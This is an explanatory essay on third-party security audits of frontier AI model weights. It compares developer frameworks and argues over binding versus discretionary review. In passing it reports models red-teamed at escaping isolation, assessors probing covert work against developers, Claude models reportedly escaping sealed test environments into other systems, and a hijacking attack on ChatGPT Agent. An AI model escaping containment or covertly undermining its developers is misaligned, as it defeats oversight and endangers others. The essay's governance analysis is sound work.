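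OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes some new practices outside the framework, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, with oversight from a board committee, so the oversight described is internal to OpenAI.

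OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models attack its training systems. The models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact other AI agents they have been isolated from. These exercises could expose ways for weights to leave the company. But they are designed to test whether a model can get out, and a thief might instead bribe an engineer or use a stolen password.

The 2025 audit clause therefore remains OpenAI's most specific published rule on outside security review. The company can change it without anyone else's consent. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed amendments, and its leadership decides whether to adopt them.

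### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said when it released the document on 28 May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer text therefore adds to the audit clause rather than replacing it.

The security section of the newer text is more specific about the kinds of check. OpenAI lists red-teaming, penetration testing, vulnerability scanning, SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification as internal and external assessments that validate its controls. It also names model weights among the assets its security programme protects. It does not say whether the SOC 2 audits cover the systems that hold those weights, or whether outsiders do any of the red-teaming.

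However, OpenAI promises less in the newer text. It describes its assessments in the present tense and does not commit to repeating them at any interval or publishing a summary. The description may still constrain the company, since California's law requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. The newer text also applies to all models that meet the legal definitions, including those below the High threshold.

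OpenAI will assess its framework at least once every 12 months. It will consider whether the text is still adequate and, if it finds that it has departed from the EU's code of practice, will draw up a plan to correct this. No outsider has a role in this assessment. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI says only that it may seek outside experts' views when it assesses risks and safeguards.

### Embedded assessors with a different task

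OpenAI has given some outsiders much deeper access, but for other purposes. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, the company offered independent assessments in September 2026 of its safety cases, its critical safeguards, its models' dangerous abilities and serious incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. The offer did not include an audit of how OpenAI protects its model weights.

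The company named its first assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR and three other research organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
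- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish what it discovers.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs after training.

None of these assignments is a review of protection against theft. Depending on the task, the assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased versions of models, and talk to the engineers responsible. A security auditor would need some of the same access. OpenAI has also published protocols on the assessors' conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication, but its security audit clause covers only the last of these.

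Critics consider even this access too narrow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

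OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors could ask to speak to more employees. But an employee might not report that colleagues routinely bypassed a control if the company had to know about the conversation first. The same restriction in a security audit would make it harder to learn whether controls work in practice.

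### Microsoft's conditional test

Microsoft rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk. For a high-risk model, it promises protection against most cybercrime groups and against insiders. METR quotes Microsoft's examples of what this requires, which include "advanced security red teaming" that simulates the groups likely to try to steal the weights.

This test is more demanding than many audits because it checks whether an attacker could reach the most important asset. Microsoft's promise to use outside testers is weaker, because it applies only "where appropriate" and Microsoft gives no criteria for deciding when that is. The company could use its own staff every time without clearly breaking the promise. To show a breach, an outsider would have to establish that a third party had been appropriate.

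Microsoft also states that its framework is subject to "independent internal audit" and board oversight. METR's excerpts include no plan to show outsiders the audit results.

### Security targets without an outside auditor

Google DeepMind takes its security levels from RAND's scale. It recommends level 2 for models that cross its first thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation, and level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI research. Level 4 is for models that could fully automate the work of any research team at Google focused on improving AI, but the company says the whole field must adopt it.

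A developer that adopted RAND's whole scale would also adopt its outside tests, which start at level 2. Google DeepMind only sets goals "in line with" RAND's levels and expects the concrete measures to change. The passages METR quotes contain no promise of a third-party test. If a model poses a serious and unmitigated risk to public safety, the company aims to share information with governments and may consider informing other organisations. This could alert outsiders to a danger, but it gives them no right to examine the company's security.

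Magic, which develops AI for writing code, also drew on RAND. If its models show proficiency in the dangerous areas it tracks, it promises stronger protection, including controls to make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and eventually for states. It lists tighter control of weights and code, and stricter separation of internal systems, but no outside test of either. Its engineers may work with external advisers when they evaluate models. The board receives quarterly reports on how the company is carrying out its policy.

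G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, has some of the most ambitious targets. At its level 2, even state-sponsored groups should be highly unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights. That goes far beyond RAND's level 2, so a level 2 commitment from G42 is very different from one by Google DeepMind. An outside review would be especially useful because few companies could credibly claim to withstand a state. In METR's excerpts, however, G42 assigns compliance reviews to a board of its own executives.

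For a model at its critical level, Meta promises to restrict access to a small number of experts and to protect the model against hacking as far as this is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Without an outside reviewer, Meta alone decides which protections cost too much. Its risk assessments can involve external experts "where appropriate", but in METR's excerpts Meta does not ask those experts to examine security.

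Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI for businesses, comes closer to an outside check. Its framework lists penetration testing and bug bounties among the controls for its products. The bounties invite outsiders to search for flaws, but Cohere does not say who carries out the penetration tests. The framework also directs customers to a website about Cohere's security and compliance, where they may find evidence of an outside audit, though the framework does not promise one.

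Amazon, NVIDIA and xAI rely on internal oversight in the passages on accountability that METR quotes. Amazon's senior leaders review its plans to reduce a serious risk and its assurance that the measures work, but Amazon does not specify who provides that assurance. NVIDIA describes separate risk teams that can intervene in product launches. xAI assigns each risk to a named owner and says it may notify law enforcement of an imminent threat. These passages concern oversight in general, so they do not show whether the companies mention outside testing among their security measures.

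### From firm duty to silence

The clauses fall into five classes according to how far they commit a company to using outsiders:

- Firm duty. OpenAI introduces its list of practices for High models, including third-party security audits, with "We will require".
- Conditional duty. Microsoft must test the defences of high-risk models, "using third parties where appropriate".
- Stated expectation. OpenAI's newer framework gives readers reason to expect outside checks by stating that "independent assessments validate effectiveness", but does not promise future ones.
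- Option. OpenAI writes of outside experts on risk that "we may solicit and obtain input" from them.
- Silence. Meta promises "security protections to prevent hacking or exfiltration", and METR's excerpts mention no outside check on them.

Of Anthropic's two superseded clauses, the one for ASL-2 would have been a firm duty and the one for ASL-3 a stated expectation. Its current policy does not mention security audits.

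A firmer clause does not always lead to a better test. OpenAI must use a third party, but a review of documents could satisfy much of its clause. Microsoft's clause allows its own employees to do the testing but requires them to simulate an attempt to steal the model weights. The most informative promise would require outsiders to carry out that simulation, name a class of attacker, and set a fixed interval between tests. None of the clauses quoted here does all of this.

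### What scores for frameworks measure

Outside assessments of the frameworks can give very different impressions, depending on what they count. METR found provisions on accountability in all twelve frameworks, while a December 2025 study that graded twelve frameworks gave seven of them 0% on internal audit. The two results are compatible because METR counted any form of oversight, including xAI's risk owners and Microsoft's internal audit, while the study's score covered only internal audit.

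That score also doesn't show whether a company uses outside review, because a company could hire external auditors without having internal ones. A zero doesn't prove that nobody inside the company audits its security, either. A large business may have an audit department that its AI framework doesn't mention, just as Cohere keeps some of its security information on a separate website. A score can also be too high, because a grader who reads only the text would have to give OpenAI credit for promising third-party audits, whether or not an auditor had examined the systems that hold its weights.

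## The case for a binding promise of outside review

Supporters of binding promises want developers to commit to outside security reviews on terms they cannot adjust once they see the results. They argue that outsiders cannot observe how well a company protects its model weights, that the company gains if people overestimate its security, and that a theft could harm people who never dealt with the company. They also object to vague wording, because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise with no definite content.

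### Why the company's own word is not enough

In late 2026, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next advanced model from November to January. It wanted to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend), according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had caused the delay. A delay of at least six weeks is expensive, which suggests the company takes the matter seriously. But outsiders cannot tell which weaknesses it wanted to fix, or whether the work will succeed.

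Outsiders may also draw the wrong conclusions from what they can observe. Brundage and colleagues describe a company that protects its public service well, with secure logins and monitoring for abuse, but leaves its training systems and weight storage comparatively exposed. A customer who tested the service would overestimate the company's security. The researchers say that at least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen, and that there are probably many similar cases the public does not know about.

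A company can overstate its security without lying. Developers judge whether their own precautions are sufficient while competing on speed and market share, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this pressures safety staff to narrow their checks or approve a system too early. Members of a close-knit team may also keep their doubts to themselves. If buyers cannot tell good security from bad, a careless company can make the same claims as a careful one at lower cost. A credible audit would help the careful company win contracts and obtain insurance, so supporters think a binding promise can also serve its commercial interests.

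A business customer can ask for a SOC 2 report or choose another supplier, but people outside the market have neither option, even though an attack planned with a stolen model could harm them. The developer bears only part of the harm from a theft, so it has reason to spend less on prevention than the public would want.

Developers can already invite outside reviewers, but Brundage and colleagues point out that they usually do so under private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A company could wait until it felt confident, then withhold an unfavourable result. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared the findings could leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said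 Anthropic had since become more open. A company that had promised a published review by a certain date could not keep a bad result private without visibly missing the deadline.

### What auditors would need to see

Brundage and colleagues want audits to rest on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Depending on the audit, this access could include model internals, training processes, records of the company's computing use, governance records and staff interviews. To protect secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

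They want auditors to consider the whole company, including its software, hardware and decision-making. Auditors would cover four kinds of risk, one of which is information security, including the theft of weights and the sabotage of models. The wide scope matters because a developer keeps many models and versions, some in data centres that customers control. An auditor who examined only the main product could correctly find it secure and miss a poorly protected copy elsewhere.

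They also recommend that auditors attack a company's defences as penetration testers do, since a checklist can miss small weaknesses that an attacker could combine. The auditors would give their full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary or a redacted version. The company could correct factual errors but should not unduly influence the conclusions.

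### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how long an audit lasts and how much the auditors can see.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can see | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, from the outside; some internal information; the company's written statements | Some honest errors, mainly about that system |
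| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the internals of key systems; security documents; past incidents; staff in several departments | Whether practice matches policy across more of the company; fraud could still escape them |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full internals of all models; detailed logs; any area that causes concern | Subtler errors and some deliberate deception |
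| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Enough to understand all the company's systems, hardware and governance | That the company has not deceived them about anything important |

Anthropic has a rule that a second person must approve an employee's access to the weights. An AAL-1 auditor might only read the company's statement that the rule exists, if the audit covered the weights at all. At AAL-2, the auditor could ask security staff how they handle urgent requests and compare their answers with records of past incidents. An AAL-3 auditor who noticed a gap in the records could investigate it as far as necessary. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to rule out that the company had falsified the records.

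Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits.

AAL-1 is a low standard for the security of weights. A company could promise an AAL-1 audit and keep that promise without a test attack on the systems that hold the weights. A binding security clause therefore needs to specify the tests as well as the level.

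### Checking a company against its own framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for a narrower task, the compliance review, which it distinguishes from an adequacy review of whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. The paper considers who could conduct the review, what information they could use, and how and when they could assess compliance. It also discusses what to disclose to outsiders and how a finding of noncompliance could affect the development and release of models.

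The paper reports that Anthropic and G42 have committed to commissioning such reviews. Anthropic's commitment is to a yearly procedural review, which remains in its current policy. G42's commitment is firmer than the passages in METR's comparison suggest, since those mention only a board of the company's own executives.

A compliance review is more useful when the framework is precise, because the reviewer can then check whether a particular test took place.

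*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* would accept a brief statement about a failed attack in place of an audit. Even that statement would give outsiders a definite claim that a later leak or investigation could prove false.

### Embedded evaluators and their remit

In September 2026, Anthropic promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes. Sam Altman of OpenAI responded that "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

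Amodei's description of the evaluators' role is broad enough to permit a review of how a company protects its model weights, but it doesn't mention weights or require such a review. Anthropic's policy commits the company to maintaining its ASL-3 security controls, so evaluators who verify its commitments could examine those controls. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators can check the "nuts and bolts" of a company's operational and safeguards practices. He also called for stronger protection against model theft, but as part of his proposals on China.

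Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had started work under this arrangement. They have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval.

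METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined beforehand, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified. These terms meet one of the main demands of people who want binding promises, because Anthropic cannot suppress a critical report after reading it.

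They do less to ensure that anyone examines security. Anthropic's four conditions for evaluators are expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. The expertise it describes is in evaluating models, not in network security, as is also the case for reviewers of its Risk Reports. METR would have to choose to examine how the weights are protected, and might need to bring in specialists.

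Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower roles. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters reports that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will work on areas including model evaluations and adversarial testing. A middle tier of evaluators would get more information than SecureBio and could publish without Anthropic's approval.

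Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that regulators choose a bank's examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

OpenAI's pilot is more restrictive. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits of its work, which will help readers judge its conclusions. However, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons that include "security risks" and protecting intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That exception would be a particular problem in a security audit, because much of the information the auditor needs is sensitive for security reasons.

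In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot but concluded that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI linked the pilot to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and did not mention the pledge. The accord is a voluntary agreement in which OpenAI and five other companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

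Mowshowitz is right about the gap in access. But Altman set no date and did not define "employee-like", so OpenAI can describe the pilot as a first step, and critics cannot prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The assignments Anthropic has described, like OpenAI's, do not include a test of whether someone could steal the weights.

### A clause that outsiders could check

In 2025, Anthropic wrote of its planned security audits that "we expect this to include independent validation" of its threat modelling and risk assessment. A company that wanted to bind itself could replace the expectation with a clause like this hypothetical one:

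> By 30 June each year, an outside security firm will test how well we protect our model weights. The firm must have no financial stake in our company and must not have designed or run the controls it tests. It will examine our threat model and every system that stores or processes the weights of our ASL-3 models, check a sample of access requests from the previous six months, and attempt to copy the weights under controlled conditions. It will assess whether our protections meet RAND's SL3 and list any missing measures. By 31 August, we will publish the firm's name, the dates and scope of its work, and its overall conclusion in its own words. If it concludes that we do not meet SL3, we will not release a more capable model until it confirms that we do.

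Each added term gives people outside the company something to check.

| Term | What the clause fixes | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | An outside firm with no stake in the company or role in its controls | Who did the work, and whether the firm has any known ties to the company |
| Scope | Threat model, all systems with the weights, access requests and a simulated theft | Whether the firm left out a system or only read documents |
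| Standard | RAND's SL3 | Whether the conclusion covers criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| Interval | A test by 30 June each year | Whether the test took place on time |
| Disclosure | The firm's own conclusion by 31 August | Whether it appeared, and whether the company's other claims agree with it |
| Consequence | No more capable release until the firm confirms that the company meets SL3 | Whether the company released one anyway |

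Suppose a company adopts this clause in January 2027 and has published nothing by the end of August. The 2025 wording would have let it say that an internal team had done the validation, or that its expectations had changed. Under the new clause, a journalist with no knowledge of computer security could report on 1 September that the company had broken its promise.

Suppose instead that the firm publishes an unfavourable conclusion in August and the company releases a more capable model in October. Anyone could then check whether the firm had confirmed that the company closed the gap. If it had not, the release would be a breach, and nobody would need access to the company's systems to prove it.

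The clause would let outsiders check whether the company kept its promise more easily than they could check its security. They would still depend on the reviewing firm's skill and on the company's honesty about where it keeps its weights. The standard also leaves room for judgement, because RAND did not design its list as a compliance regime. Publishing only the overall conclusion would keep details of weaknesses from attackers but would also prevent other experts from checking the firm's reasoning.

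The more a bad verdict would hurt the company, the more reason it has to hire a lenient firm. The company could reduce this temptation by giving an outside body the final say over which firm it hires, much as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers of its Risk Reports. Opponents of a binding clause also cite its cost, the risk to secrets and the shortage of qualified auditors.

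### When the company can repeal its promise

A company can delete a clause it wrote itself, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it removed both of its audit clauses. It had also abandoned part of a September 2023 promise to define its next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without fully defining ASL-4.

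Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. However, that policy did not contain the detailed "warning sign evaluations" that Anthropic had also promised.

The episode shows both the weakness of a voluntary promise and its value. Anthropic needed no outside consent to change the promise. But Obsolete could identify the change because the original promise specified what the company would do and when, and because Anthropic kept the old versions online. The main list of changes didn't highlight the removal, although a marked-up comparison on the same page discussed it. Anthropic had to explain itself in public, which is a real burden but a much smaller one than delaying an important model.

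A company could make its promise harder to abandon by committing to give 90 days' public notice before weakening the clause and to finish any review already under way on the original terms. If it then canceled an audit because it learned that the result would be bad, it would be openly breaching its policy instead of making a routine update. California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, which could also give the clause legal weight while it remained in force.

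Promises can also influence other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that responsible practices spread when developers compete for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Altman's quick response to the embedded evaluator commitment fits this view, though OpenAI's restrictive pilot shows that a practice can become weaker as it spreads.

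Brundage and colleagues also expect early norms on access and disclosure to shape what formal oversight can later require. A company that tried a detailed clause would learn which terms work in practice, for example whether two months is enough time to prepare a public summary.

A voluntary promise does not restrain companies that never make one. The same researchers warn that if only some developers accept audits, the responsible ones pay for them while the public remains exposed to the least careful. InfoCom reports a similar argument from Amodei, that the public would be at risk if even one company went back on its voluntary commitments. He now wants the law to require auditing and embedded evaluators, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his warning that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

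## The case for leaving outside review to the developer's judgment

Supporters of discretion want developers to decide when to bring in outside reviewers, whom to choose and what to show them. They do not necessarily oppose outside review. Anthropic and OpenAI both arrange some, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, recommends it "in appropriate contexts". Supporters object to fixing the terms of review before anyone knows which checks will be useful.

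Five arguments support leaving outside review to the developer's judgment. Some would count against any outside review, but most count only against a badly drafted requirement, which a company could fix without dropping its promise of outside review.

| Argument | What it counts against | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Security methods change faster than written rules | Clauses that list particular controls or tests | Fix the outcome and leave the method open |
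| Outsiders with deep access can leak secrets | Any outside review, whether voluntary or required | Vetted reviewers who work on site |
| Few assessors have the right skills | An immediate duty to test against state attackers | Phased deadlines |
| A fixed duty rewards passing the audit | Predictable tests with a pass mark | Let outsiders choose the attack, and publish the gaps |
| A company that binds itself alone bears extra costs | A costly promise by a single company | A promise that depends on rivals, or a rule for all |

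### Confirming an assessment or testing it another way

The Forum's report on third-party assessment argues that different situations call for different checks. An outsider can confirm a developer's assessment by examining the developer's own work, for example by repeating its tests, asking whether they measure the right thing, or checking whether the results support the conclusion. An outsider can also test how robust the assessment is by using different methods, including trying to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would. Developers sometimes hire outsiders for expertise they lack, in which case the outsiders do part of the assessment rather than check it.

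The Forum wrote about tests of AI models and left broader auditing aside, but its distinction also applies to the security of model weights. Suppose a company claims that a criminal gang could not steal its weights, and cites an intrusion test by its own staff. A reviewer asked to confirm the claim would repeat that test or check whether it covered every route in the threat model. A reviewer asked to test the claim's robustness would ignore the company's plan and look for a way in, perhaps through a contractor's laptop that the company had not considered.

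Having outsiders review a developer's own tests is sometimes better than having them repeat the tests independently. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it tested how dangerous a malicious user could make the model with further training. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies had the infrastructure and expertise to repeat this work. OpenAI therefore asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks. Their comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Requiring an independent repeat of the experiment might have led to a worse check at a higher cost.

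The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while a model near one might need both kinds of check. That is sensible, but a developer with weak defences would have reason to choose the check less likely to expose them. The Forum acknowledges that document review cannot match a dedicated attack at finding new routes, and outsiders could not tell whether a developer had chosen document review for that reason or to save money. A rule could require both kinds of check above a stated threshold and leave the choice to the developer below it.

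### Written rules and changing methods

Anthropic's experience is good evidence that detailed rules go out of date. Its first policy, from 2023, required an evaluation every three months, a fixed share of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities, and a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous threshold. Anthropic replaced all three requirements in October 2024. The three-month schedule had pushed staff to test often instead of thoroughly, and Anthropic's techniques could not reliably predict the sixfold buffer. Anthropic had also replaced some placeholder tests with better ones, although one reading of the policy required an amendment first. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic concluded that it "needed to incorporate more flexibility" into its policies.

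These examples concern tests of models, whose methods are still immature. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that the results are informative beyond the specific settings tested. Security testing has less of this problem because testers can attack the system that holds the weights. But a security clause can become outdated too. If it requires auditors to inspect a particular login system, the company may keep that system after a better one becomes available.

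Anthropic went further in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replacing lists of controls for future models with arguments that a developer should be able to make. For a model that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons, the developer should "make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using its products or by stealing its weights. If a model could replace the few experts able to design new weapons of this kind, the argument should also cover well-resourced attackers. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security roughly at RAND's SL4. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them unilaterally. They specify the attacker and the harm but let the developer choose its defences.

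However, moving from lists of controls to such arguments makes outside review more important. Almost anyone can compare a company's controls with a list, but judging whether an argument is strong enough takes expertise, and a verdict is more credible from someone with no stake in the company. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and which arguments are adequate. In the meantime, it suggests, auditors or standards bodies could do this under voluntary arrangements.

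The complaint about rigidity is also weaker for protections that already exist. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of the policy, gave his personal reasons for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks lists make sense where people have a good idea of what belongs on them, which he considers at least moderately true of Anthropic's ASL-3 protections.

The best reply to this argument is to fix the outcome and leave the method open. A clause could require that a team with a criminal gang's skills be unable to copy the model weights in two months. That requirement would still make sense if the company replaced all its controls. It could still become outdated as new kinds of attacker appear. A clause written in 2025 to cover gangs and corporate spies might have left out the company's own AI models. In 2026, Claude models reached the internet from test environments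 that were supposed to be sealed, and then got into other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A clause could deal with this by letting the outside reviewer add new kinds of attacker each year.

### Outsiders as a route for leaks

A security auditor learns where the weights are, who can reach them and which defences are weakest. A thief might find the auditor's laptop easier to attack than the company's servers. An auditor might also take a job with a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI worried about embedded evaluators taking proprietary information to competitors. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants assessors to show that they can protect sensitive material before companies give it to them, and wants companies to share only what is necessary.

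Anthropic has applied similar caution to its own staff. Its policy used to require that all employees with regular clearance receive the fully unredacted Risk Report. In July 2026, it lowered the requirement to at least 200 people because some of the information might be too sensitive to share so widely.

Outside review does create a risk of leaks, but the same reviewer with the same access is as likely to leak whether the company invited the review or had to accept it. A requirement adds risk only when it forces a review the company would have skipped, imposes a reviewer the company does not trust, or schedules the review at a bad time, such as during an intrusion. Anthropic and OpenAI also seem to think they can manage the risk, since both have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

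Vetted reviewers could work on the company's premises, use its machines and leave their detailed notes there. They could try to copy fake model weights, so they would not need to handle the real ones to show that theft was possible. In 2024, Anthropic planned to place similar decoys on its systems to detect intruders.

Some precautions would make the review less useful. Reuters reports that people in the negotiations discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, which could make engineers less candid. Another proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would reduce an already small supply of reviewers.

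Secrecy is a good reason to let the developer vet reviewers and control where they work, but a weaker reason to let it withhold evidence, because judging the risk may require information that the developer considers a trade secret.

### The shortage of qualified assessors

The Frontier Model Forum says few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and calls deep knowledge of AI together with expertise in fields such as cybersecurity "a rare combination". Anthropic's policy makes a similar point about outside reviews of its Risk Reports, stating that "there are no well-established organizations or procedures for this sort of practice" and describing its own reviews as an experiment.

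Karnofsky explains that a shortage of suitable reviewers would make a company cautious because a reviewer sees secret evidence and then comments on it in public, with the credibility of having been chosen by the company. If the reviewer is unfair, the company may be unable to respond without revealing the evidence. Karnofsky also wanted reviewers with no apparent conflicts of interest, but many Anthropic employees socialise with people in AI safety and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to review the company. As of February 2026, Anthropic had little experience of external review beyond a partial pilot that covered one of its four threat models. Karnofsky did not want the company to make a promise it might regret because no suitable reviewer was available.

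These difficulties are serious for reviews of Risk Reports, but less so for security audits at the lower RAND levels, where qualified firms are easier to find. Qualified testers are harder to find for tests that simulate an attack by an intelligence agency, especially if the testers must also understand the unusual systems that train and run large models.

Government specialists could fill part of this gap. In 2025, a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The team first thought attackers could not exploit them. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and got past the product's protections in about half of its attempts, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The attack could have let an intruder control the computer the agent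 was using and impersonate the user on other websites. A team that knew only conventional cybersecurity might have stopped at its first conclusion. However, the team tested a product rather than the systems that store model weights, and Karnofsky doubts that government agencies will want to judge individual companies in public.

A small pool of reviewers also makes conflicts of interest more likely. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

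A company could respond to the shortage of qualified firms by phasing its deadlines. It could promise to have its defenses tested against criminal gangs within a year and against state attackers two years later. If it could not find a qualified firm by then, it could postpone the test, provided it published the qualifications it had looked for and how it had searched.

An early promise might also increase the supply of reviewers. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund argue that a commitment to work with outside reviewers would credibly signal demand and help new organisations form. Until then, they write, Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework". Karnofsky makes a similar argument for Anthropic's existing commitment, which applies only at a very high level of capability. He thinks it signals to potential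 reviewers that work is coming and puts pressure on Anthropic to gain experience now. He concedes that the threshold should ideally be somewhat lower, and says the company set it there partly because it lacked the time to refine it. The disagreement is therefore mainly about timing. Less than eight months after Karnofsky wrote, METR's evaluators had started work inside Anthropic, though not as security auditors.

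### Passing the audit instead of improving security

People under pressure to meet a target may satisfy its wording and neglect its purpose, which Karnofsky calls "goodharting". He offers Anthropic's security work as a possible example. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company concentrated on a handful of measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky credits the standard with expanding the company's security capacity, but worries that it drew effort away from less glamorous improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required, and some believed it meant protecting the weights from skilled employees with authorised access to them.

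Harsh consequences can also distort judgement. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to pause development if it concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models had not crossed them, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. A clause that blocked the next release after a bad audit, like the hypothetical one in the previous section, would put similar pressure on staff and auditors.

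One remedy is to make the test harder to prepare for. A company can rehearse for an auditor who arrives on a known date with a known checklist, but it can do much less to prepare for an outside team that chooses its own route, as in the Forum's robustness tests. If the company did not know which systems the team would attack, the team would be more likely to find a neglected one.

An audit clause could also separate the finding from the penalty. Anthropic's Risk Reports are meant to describe the current level of risk, whatever it is, and Karnofsky thinks it is easier to be honest in such a report than in one that must show the company has met a standard. The clause could similarly require the company to publish the gaps in general terms, with a date for closing each one, and block a release only if a serious gap remained open after that date. This would reduce the pressure for a favourable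 verdict, but the company would have less reason to fix problems before the auditors arrived.

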